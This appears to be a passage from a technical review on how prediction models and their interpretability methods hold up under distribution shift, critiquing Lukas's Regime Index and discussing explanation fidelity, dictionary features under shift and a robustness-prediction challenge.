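Choosing a model by its results at particular hospitals means that its score there is no longer an independent test. One remedy is to hold out some environments for choosing the model and others for testing it. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) does this for a model of deaths from sepsis. The researchers set aside one of four patient cohorts, then held out each of the remaining three in turn to choose among 11 settings for how strongly to penalize complexity.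 They then tested the chosen model on the cohort they had set aside.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* favors testing on each environment in turn over reserving a single region for testing, because rotation uses all the data and shows how much performance varies. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* agrees, but notes that the model's developers usually carry out the rotation themselves. Rotation also requires many patients in each environment, which may take an international collaboration.

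Lin and colleagues consider a prospective test stronger evidence. The researchers fix the linear and flexible models before anyone examines the outcomes in a new environment. They also state in advance which of the flexible model's extra rules they expect to hold, and record how the new environment differs in its measurements and in which people enter the data. A failed prediction can then show which rule didn't transfer, whereas comparing overall scores would show only that something went wrong.

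The final choice should reflect the decisions the model will inform. In medicine, for example, a small difference in average error may not matter, but unstable predictions near the threshold for treatment can change who gets treated.

### A robustness condition for interpretability

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, put a comparison between two sets of data into the definition of interpretability itself. They begin with a target model M, which can be a person or a simple model. A procedure gives M some information, perhaps extracted from a more complex model, and M becomes M′. The new model must belong to the same class, so a linear model can receive new weights but not interactions. The procedure is (δ, γ)-interpretable if

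$$e(M', S_T) \le \delta\, e(M, S_T)$$

and

$$e(M', S_R) - e(M', S_T) \le \gamma\,\big[e(M, S_R) - e(M, S_T)\big].$$

Here e is the error on a sample, S_T is a sample from the target distribution, and S_R is a sample from another distribution used to test robustness. A lower δ means the information reduced the target's error more. A lower γ means M′ loses less accuracy than M did when tested on S_R instead of S_T. The 2017 paper describes S_R as adversarial, while Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, also allow it to come from a distribution shift or random noise.

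For the GAM's row in the table, let M be the linear model and M′ the GAM, which is allowed because a straight line is one of the curves that a GAM can use. Hospital D is the target and Hospital F is the robustness test. The GAM reduces the error at Hospital D from 12% to 9%, so δ is 9/12 = 0.75. From Hospital D to Hospital F, the GAM's error rises by 7 points and the linear model's by 2, so the procedure that produced the GAM multiplied the gap between the hospitals by γ = 7/2 = 3.5.

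With Hospital E as the robustness test, γ is 2/1 = 2, which still looks bad even though the GAM makes fewer mistakes than the linear model at both D and E. The condition compares increases in error, so it has the same weakness as Lukas's rule for judging models by how much they degrade. Dividing the GAM's error in the new environment by the linear model's would avoid this problem. The ratio is 11/13 = 0.85 at Hospital E, where the GAM does better than the linear model, and 16/14 = 1.14 at Hospital F, where it does worse.

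Dhurandhar and colleagues report γ as 0, normally an excellent score, when there was no robustness test. In those cases they treat S_R as identical to S_T, so both sides of the inequality are zero and any value of γ would satisfy it.

The definition measures usefulness more than understanding. In one example, a semiconductor engineer read a short rule list, found a problem with the gas flows, and reduced the wafer failure rate from 20% to 19%, which gives a δ of 0.95. A rule that the engineer understood perfectly but could not use would have a δ of 1.

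### The Regime Index

Testing models of increasing complexity requires data from several environments. Lukas proposes a scorecard with five indicators, the Regime Index, for judging in advance whether simple or complex models are likely to work better in a field.

| Indicator | One point | No points |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal stability | AUROC falls by more than 0.05 over two to five years | Mechanisms stay the same for decades |
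| Context invariance | Models need retraining at each institution | Everyone produces the data in the same way |
| Data for the complexity | Fewer than 100 cases per dimension | More than 1,000 cases per dimension |
| Ground truth | Outcomes are noisy substitutes, or experts disagree about them | Outcomes are unambiguous |
| Causal knowledge | Causes are unknown, disputed or impossible to build in | Physical laws constrain the model |

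A "dimension" here is one of the independent quantities needed to describe how the data arise. Lukas calls the number of dimensions D_eff and suggests estimating it from the number of variables in expert guidelines, from statistical measures of the data, or from the point at which adding more cases stops improving a model.

A field that scores 3 to 5 in total is in the Shifting Regime, where Lukas would require a simple or otherwise tightly constrained model. A field that scores 0 to 1 is in the Stable Regime, where he favours complex models. Fields that score 1.5 to 2.5 are Borderline. Any field that scores a point for temporal instability is at least Borderline, whatever its total.

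For Borderline fields, Lukas requires a Compression Superiority Test. The modeller trains a simple model with inputs chosen by experts and a complex model on the same data, then tests both on shifted data. The complex model must do better by more than a chosen margin. This rule is sensible and close to what Lin and colleagues recommend, but Lukas does not specify the margin.

He also offers a formula, the Viability Gap:

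$$\mathcal{V} = \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{N}{D_{\text{eff}}}\right) - \mathcal{B}(\rho), \qquad \mathcal{B}(\rho) = 2.8 + \frac{3}{1+e^{10(\rho-0.45)}}.$$

N is the number of cases and ρ is the stability of the signal. The boundary 𝓑 is the amount of data a complex model supposedly needs, on a logarithmic scale. A positive gap means there is enough data, and a negative gap means there is too little.

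For intensive care, Lukas uses 50,000 stays and a D_eff of 10, which makes the first term 3.7. The boundary is 4.3 and the gap −0.6 if ρ is 0.45, but the boundary is about 3.3 and the gap about +0.4 if ρ is 0.6. The gap changes sign at a ρ of about 0.53, and Lukas explains how to estimate D_eff but not ρ. He also says he chose the boundary for illustration and did not calibrate it on data, so the formula cannot decide a real case.

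### Testing the index on 15 fields

Lukas scored 15 fields on the index and compared each score with the type of model that had won in that field. The two agreed in 13 of the 15 fields (86.7%, 95% interval 62.1% to 96.3%). Ten fields were in the Shifting Regime, including sepsis, credit default and stock returns, and simple models won eight of them. Complex models won all of the other five, which were protein structure, weather, image classification, board games and machine translation.

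One of the two exceptions was predicting income from US census data. A neural network trained on men and tested on women reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for logistic regression. Lukas notes that the data date from 1994 and that the shift from men to women may have favoured patterns that transfer. In the other exception, a deep network predicted psychiatric deterioration slightly better than clinical scores, 0.73 against 0.71. He suspects the network used medication times that reflected nursing shifts, and calls this result a probable false positive, though he still counts it as a miss for the index.

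Lukas calls the synthesis exploratory and acknowledges that he selected the fields to span both regimes. He includes the five stable fields as "face-validity anchors", and few people would have expected a simple model to do best at protein folding. Without those five, the index is right in eight cases out of ten, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 94%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. All ten cases have scores of 3 or 4, so always choosing the simple model in medicine, finance and policy would have worked equally well without the index.

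The definition of winning also changes between regimes. Lukas's rule that the model that degrades less wins applies only in the Shifting Regime, where logistic regression won the intensive-care comparison under it. But in the same regime, the psychiatric network won with a lead of 0.02 after the shift. If scores after the shift decided every field in the Shifting Regime, simple models would win six, complex models would win three, and recidivism would be tied at 0.65. In credit default, one of the six, the simple model would win by only 0.003.

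Lukas calls the indicators binary but permits half points, so the totals are less certain than they appear. With strictly yes-or-no scoring, the only possible Borderline total would be 2. None of the 15 fields was Borderline, so the synthesis provides no evidence about the cases where a modeller would most need guidance. For the same reason, his check on the threshold was bound to find the same agreement at 2 as at 3.

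Intensive care received half a point for data, but it should have received zero because it has 5,000 cases per dimension, well above the threshold of 1,000. Correcting this would lower its total from 4 to 3.5 and leave it in the same regime.

Temporal stability depends on which model someone uses to measure it. Intensive care counts as unstable under Lukas's neural network but stable under his logistic regression. In the loan data, the largest drop was 0.039, which is below the threshold, yet Lukas lists changing conditions among the reasons for that field's score of 3.

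A fair validation would select fields by a fixed rule before anyone looked at the results, and include plenty with intermediate scores. The people scoring the fields should not know which model won. Both models in each comparison should have the same data and equally careful tuning, and a model should count as the winner only if its error after the shift is lower by a margin set in advance. The index should also beat a simple rule of thumb. About 20 fields would be enough to distinguish an index that is right 80% of the time from random guessing, but distinguishing it from a rule of thumb that is right 70% of the time would take about 150.

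Lukas offers predictions that could count against him. He expects that by 2029, black-box foundation models in prospective multicentre trials will often fail to beat validated clinical scores by at least 0.05 AUROC on common tasks. "Often" is somewhat vague, but such trials would be much better evidence than the 15 fields.

### When only one environment is available

A modeller with records from only one hospital may still find several environments in them, such as different years, wards or measuring devices, and can hold out each one as a whole. Testing on a later period at the same hospital is worthwhile, although de Jong and colleagues describe it as the weakest form of external validation.

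If nothing identifies the environments, Lin and colleagues suggest drawing repeated samples from the data to see how much the model's coefficients and results change, and checking how accuracy changes with more data. These checks would show that Lasso keeps switching between two nearly identical thermometers. They would not catch the portable X-ray rule, which a learner would choose in almost every sample from Hospital A. Adding artificial noise to the inputs has a similar limitation, because the noise may not resemble the changes in practice.

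The most useful step may be to ask how the data came about. Someone who knows the hospital can consider what each input stands in for, and whether that would change with a new device, policy or member of staff. Lukas's indicators are useful prompts for this discussion, even if their total is not a reliable guide. Lin and colleagues think a linear model may be a cautious choice when little is known about future changes, provided someone also checks whether its straight-line relationships are likely to last.

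### Retraining or a simpler fixed model

Lukas argues that a hospital only delays failure by retraining a complex model whenever conditions change. Each update needs outcomes from the new conditions, which may not arrive until the old model has done harm. Predictions can also flip between versions, which makes doctors trust them less, and regulators struggle to approve a model that keeps changing.

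The length-of-stay example shows when retraining would be better. Suppose the straight line relating age to length of stay never changes, but the bend around it shrinks by half a day each year, from two days in year 1 to zero in year 5. The table gives the squared error of three ideal models, excluding noise.

| Year | Flexible, trained once in year 1 | Linear, trained once in year 1 | Flexible, retrained on the previous year |
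|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Average | 1.88 | 0.88 | 0.25 |

Retraining does best on average, but each new version is trained on only one year of data. If having so little data raises its squared error by more than about 0.63 relative to the linear model's, the linear model does better over the four years. Also, if outcomes took an extra year to arrive, the retrained model's squared error would be 1 in each of years 3 to 5, while the linear model's would average 0.42.

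Experiments have not settled the question. *Drift Happens* (2026) measures how different neural networks age without retraining and treats retraining as a separate line of research. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares different retraining policies. Intervening selectively cut retraining costs by about 73% compared with continuous retraining, with only a modest loss in the model's ability to rank cases. This comparison doesn't show whether a simpler fixed model would have done as well. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* points out that many methods for adapting a model need data from the new environment in advance.

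A hospital can also retrain a simple model. Lukas estimates that intensive-care data stay useful for about three years, that the hospital in his study adds about 7,000 suitable stays a year, and that a 12-variable model needs at least 1,200 cases. By those figures, the hospital could refit such a model on entirely new data about every two months. If only the overall risk has changed, it can keep the model's weights and update the intercept, the constant that sets the average prediction. De Jong and colleagues expect this adjustment will often be necessary, even for a model whose inputs they selected for stability.

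## Simple explanations of large models when inputs change

A hospital that uses a complex model can still give its doctors a simple post-hoc explanation of it. Researchers usually judge an explanation by its fidelity, meaning how closely its predictions match the model's. Rudin argues that every such explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always agreed with the model would make the model unnecessary. In a new environment, the cases the explanation gets wrong may become common.

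*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) illustrates how an explanation can fail when inputs change. Suppose a black box predicts intensive care when thermometer B reads above 39 degrees, and its explanation uses the same rule with thermometer A. In the original data, from Hospital A, the two thermometers always agree, so the explanation has perfect fidelity. At Hospital B, thermometer A reads 1 degree too high. The black box works as well as before, but the explanation now gives a different answer from the black box for every patient whose temperature is between 38 and 39.

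An explanation can also remain faithful to a model that fails on new inputs. If a black box relies on the portable X-ray flag and its explanation correctly describes this, the explanation keeps its perfect fidelity at Hospital B, even though the model fails there. A robust explanation still describes the model when inputs change, but this doesn't guarantee that the model still predicts the outcome, or vice versa.

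*Faithful to What?* (2025) found signs of both problems in data on Californian homes. The study used a linear model to approximate a neural network trained on the middle 80% of homes by income. For the lowest-income 10%, the linear model's fidelity fell to 0.289, where 1 is perfect, because the network's behaviour there was highly nonlinear. For the highest-income 10%, fidelity held steady even though the network's own fit to the task changed.

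Simplified versions of a model's internal workings can mislead people about how the model handles new kinds of input. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes cases where the original model handled such inputs and the simplified version failed, and others where the simplified version did better. In the latter cases, someone who studied only the simplified version would trust the original model too much.

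### Shifting probability toward the errors

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves that a shift can expose an explanation's hidden errors. The theorem compares the true relationship between inputs and outcome, treated as a model, with a second model built from the explanation. It makes two assumptions about them:

1. On the original data, their average losses differ by at most ε₀.
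2. In some region of the data, the explanation's average loss is higher by at least δ.

Now create a new population by drawing a share 1 − λ of cases from the original data and a share λ from that region alone. In the first part, the explanation's extra loss is at least −ε₀, because the two models perform similarly there. In the second part, it is at least δ. The average extra loss is therefore at least

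$$\lambda\delta - (1-\lambda)\varepsilon_0 \;\ge\; \lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0.$$

To guarantee an extra loss of Δ, we set the right-hand side equal to Δ and solve for λ:

$$\lambda = \frac{\Delta + \varepsilon_0}{\delta}.$$

With Δ = 0.10, ε₀ = 0.02 and δ = 0.40, λ is 0.12/0.40 = 0.30.

For example, suppose 5% of a hospital's patients have chronic lung disease, which the explanation ignores. Its error rate is 40 percentage points higher than the true model's for those patients and the same for everyone else. The overall difference is only 2 points, so a test at that hospital would barely reveal it. At a new hospital with λ = 0.30, the share of patients with lung disease is 0.7 × 5% + 30% = 33.5%, and the difference is 13.4 points. (The theorem guarantees only 10 points because it allows for an explanation that did slightly better than the true model on the original data.)

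Li calls the shift modest, but here it raises the share of patients with lung disease from a twentieth to a third. Li also describes the true model as unaffected, but the theorem only limits the change in its loss to λ times the largest possible loss. If the loss is the share of mistakes, it could change by up to 30 percentage points, three times the difference the theorem guarantees.

The theorem's assumption about the region is also stronger than Li's claim that any simplification must differ from the model on some inputs. The theorem requires the explanation to do substantially worse, on average, in a region that already has some probability in the original data. The thermometer explanation doesn't meet that condition, because the two thermometers never disagree at Hospital A. Hospital B produces readings that Hospital A never had, so no reweighting of Hospital A's patients could have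 exposed the error.

The proof holds for any second model that performs about as well on the original data, whether or not it is an explanation, so the theorem is a result about underspecification. Li's remedy is to have a language model write many explanations that each support accurate predictions, then combine them. The same argument would apply to the combined explanation if it also had a region where it did badly.

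### Fitting an explanation to the worst shift

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed an early remedy called ROPE, short for Robust Post hoc Explanations. Where an ordinary method looks for the explanation E that best matches the black box M on the original data, ROPE looks for the one that matches it best under the worst shift in a chosen family D:

$$\min_E \; \max_{d \in D} \; \text{average disagreement between } E(x+d) \text{ and } M(x+d)$$

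Each shift d adds a fixed amount to each input. The family of shifts limits how far any one input can move and their total movement, so it includes shifts that change only a few inputs. Because the worst shift is hard to compute, the researchers allow a separate worst shift for each case. This can only increase the disagreement, so an explanation does at least as well on the original version as on this one.

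With a limit of 1 degree, the family includes a shift that raises thermometer A's reading and leaves B's unchanged. This shift changes the explanation's predictions but not the black box's, so ROPE would favour an explanation that uses thermometer B. More generally, suppose the average worst-case disagreement is at most ε. If one input changes by an amount within the limit, the resulting changes in the explanation's output and the black box's output differ by at most 2ε on average.

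In 2020 Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on a five-layer neural network, using records of defendants on bail, school students and patients who might have diabetes. They built each explanation on data from one state, school district or county and tested it on another. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, explain individual predictions with local linear models, while MUSE produces sets of rules. The table shows fidelity, or how often the explanation and the network gave the same prediction, before and after the shift.

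| Explanation | Bail | School | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

ROPE with several rule sets had the highest fidelity before and after the shift. The single logistic regression lost the least fidelity, but its fidelity after the shift was never higher than SHAP's. Judging explanations by how much fidelity they lose therefore has the same weakness as Lukas's rule for judging models. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from small networks and the explanation methods of the time.

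### Dictionary features under shift

As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A dictionary-based explainer approximates each list as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents.

Researchers learn the dictionary from one collection of text. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when the text changes. New text can rotate the directions in which the activations are largest, while the dictionary stays aligned with the old directions. They call the distance between the two sets of directions the faithfulness gap, and prove that the extra information the dictionary misses lies between two multiples of the gap squared.

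Suppose activations are two-dimensional, with an average squared value of 4 along the main direction and 1 at right angles to it. If a dictionary has only one direction, at an angle θ to the main one, its average squared reconstruction error is 3 sin²θ higher than that of an aligned dictionary. The increase is about 0.09 at 10 degrees and 0.75 at 30 degrees.

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE) repairs the dictionary in two steps. It rotates the dictionary to match the main directions in the new activations, then adjusts individual features to reconstruct those activations more accurately. Each feature still responds to the same text with the same strength, but the direction it represents can change.

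Lim and colleagues trained dictionaries for two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. They tested the dictionaries on web text written after each model's training data ended, on financial filings, and on prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. One measure, comprehensiveness, is how much a model's score for its prediction falls when the researchers remove the 32 features the explainer ranks highest. A larger fall suggests the explainer has found features the model uses. The table gives the results for GPT-2 and then Pythia with transcoders, which are dictionaries that reproduce what one component of a layer does.

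| Dictionary | Newer web text | Financial filings | Misleading prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.02 / 1.09 | 1.03 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 1.02 |
| Retrained on the new text | 1.12 / 1.32 | 1.03 / 0.82 | 0.53 / 1.39 |
| SAEBoost (adds features for what the original misses) | 1.48 / 1.30 | 1.54 / 1.30 | 0.92 / 1.53 |
| GAE | 1.49 / 1.35 | 1.62 / 1.65 | 0.96 / 1.69 |

GAE did best in all six comparisons. It used only about 2,000 unlabelled activations and took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia, whereas retraining took about 39 minutes and 4 hours. The comparisons don't include scores on the original text, so they measure how much adapting the dictionary helps but not how much the shift harmed it. On a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, GAE raised comprehensiveness on the misleading prompts only from 0.789 to 0.794.

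Misalignment is only part of the problem, because a perfectly aligned dictionary can be a worse guide to what the model uses than a misaligned one. When the researchers applied only the rotation to GPT-2's dictionary on the misleading prompts, the faithfulness gap fell from 7.63 to zero, but comprehensiveness also fell, from 0.74 to 0.44. With both steps, the gap was 1.59 and comprehensiveness was 0.96.

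An adapted feature may also need a new label. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can change its meaning or effect while still responding to the same text. In one prompt where GPT-2 predicted the word "American", the three selected features together pushed away from nationality words in the original dictionary and towards them in the adapted one. GPT-2 was identical in both cases because GAE changes only the explainer, whereas the eX2L method changes the network.

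### Describing one weight at a time

Researchers can also make the language model itself simpler. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description could predict where each of the remaining weights matters. Their procedure works as follows:

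1. Set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those places to another language model, which writes up to 100 short programs that each try to identify where the weight matters.
3. For each program, restore the weight only where the program says it matters, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. Then restore it only everywhere else.
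4. Keep the program that scores best, and call the weight interpretable if the first test recovers at least 75% of the loss and the second at most 25%.

The program may select at most half of all positions, because a program that selected every position would pass without describing anything. In one successful case, a weight in a model of Python code mattered at the words "import" and "from".

A program might still fit quirks of the text used to write it. To check, the researchers cut each body of text into 12 slices, wrote and chose the programs using one slice, and scored them on the others. A weight counted as robustly interpretable only if its average score over ten held-out slices was at least 0.75 and clearly above an uninterpretable weight's expected score, given how much the scores varied. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed.

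| Model | Same text | One held-out slice | Ten held-out slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. On the strictest test, the difference between them grows from a factor of less than two to more than six. Using a different language model to write the programs changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

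"Robust" here means that a description works on more text of the same kind. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave distribution shift for later work. Such a shift matters because the weight that responds to Python's "from" may do something different, or nothing, in English stories, where "from" is also common. The code model also predicts English much worse than Python, with a loss of 3.70 compared with 2.34. Even if a description held up on English, it would show only where the weight matters, and the model's predictions there could still be poor.

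### Predicting whether a correct answer will survive

A competition launched in July 2026 tests whether interpretability methods can identify when a model answers correctly for unreliable reasons. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) give entrants a mathematics problem, a language model that solves it and a way of changing the problem. Entrants must predict whether the model will still answer correctly after the change. The organisers label a model non-robust on a problem if it gets most of the changed versions wrong.

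Mathematicians create these versions by writing the solution as a short program whose inputs are the numbers in the problem. In one geometry problem, the organisers can change the lengths of a triangle's sides and compute the new answer. They can also reword the problem, rename its variables, add typing errors or irrelevant facts, or remove a premise so that it has no solution.

The organisers plan to use at least eight models, with 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for testing, which gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. They exclude cases where the label is unclear. This reduces labelling errors but also makes the task easier than auditing a model in practice.

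In selected early examples, rewording one problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy on it from 100% to 60%, and adding typing errors to another reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 30%. If each percentage comes from ten attempts, which seems likely given the round numbers, the drop from 60% to 30% could easily be due to chance.

The organisers also tried two simple methods on one small model. A classifier using the model's internal activations reached 58.4% accuracy, and one using signs of the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both estimates are very uncertain. The rules allow any such statistic, so an entry could win by measuring confidence without explaining how the model solves anything.

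No results had appeared by early October 2026. Entries close on 25 October and the workshop is on 11 December, according to Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* page. Štefánik and colleagues plan to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December. If entrants claim to have found the mechanism behind a model's answers, their method should at least predict the robustness of those answers better than the confidence method does.
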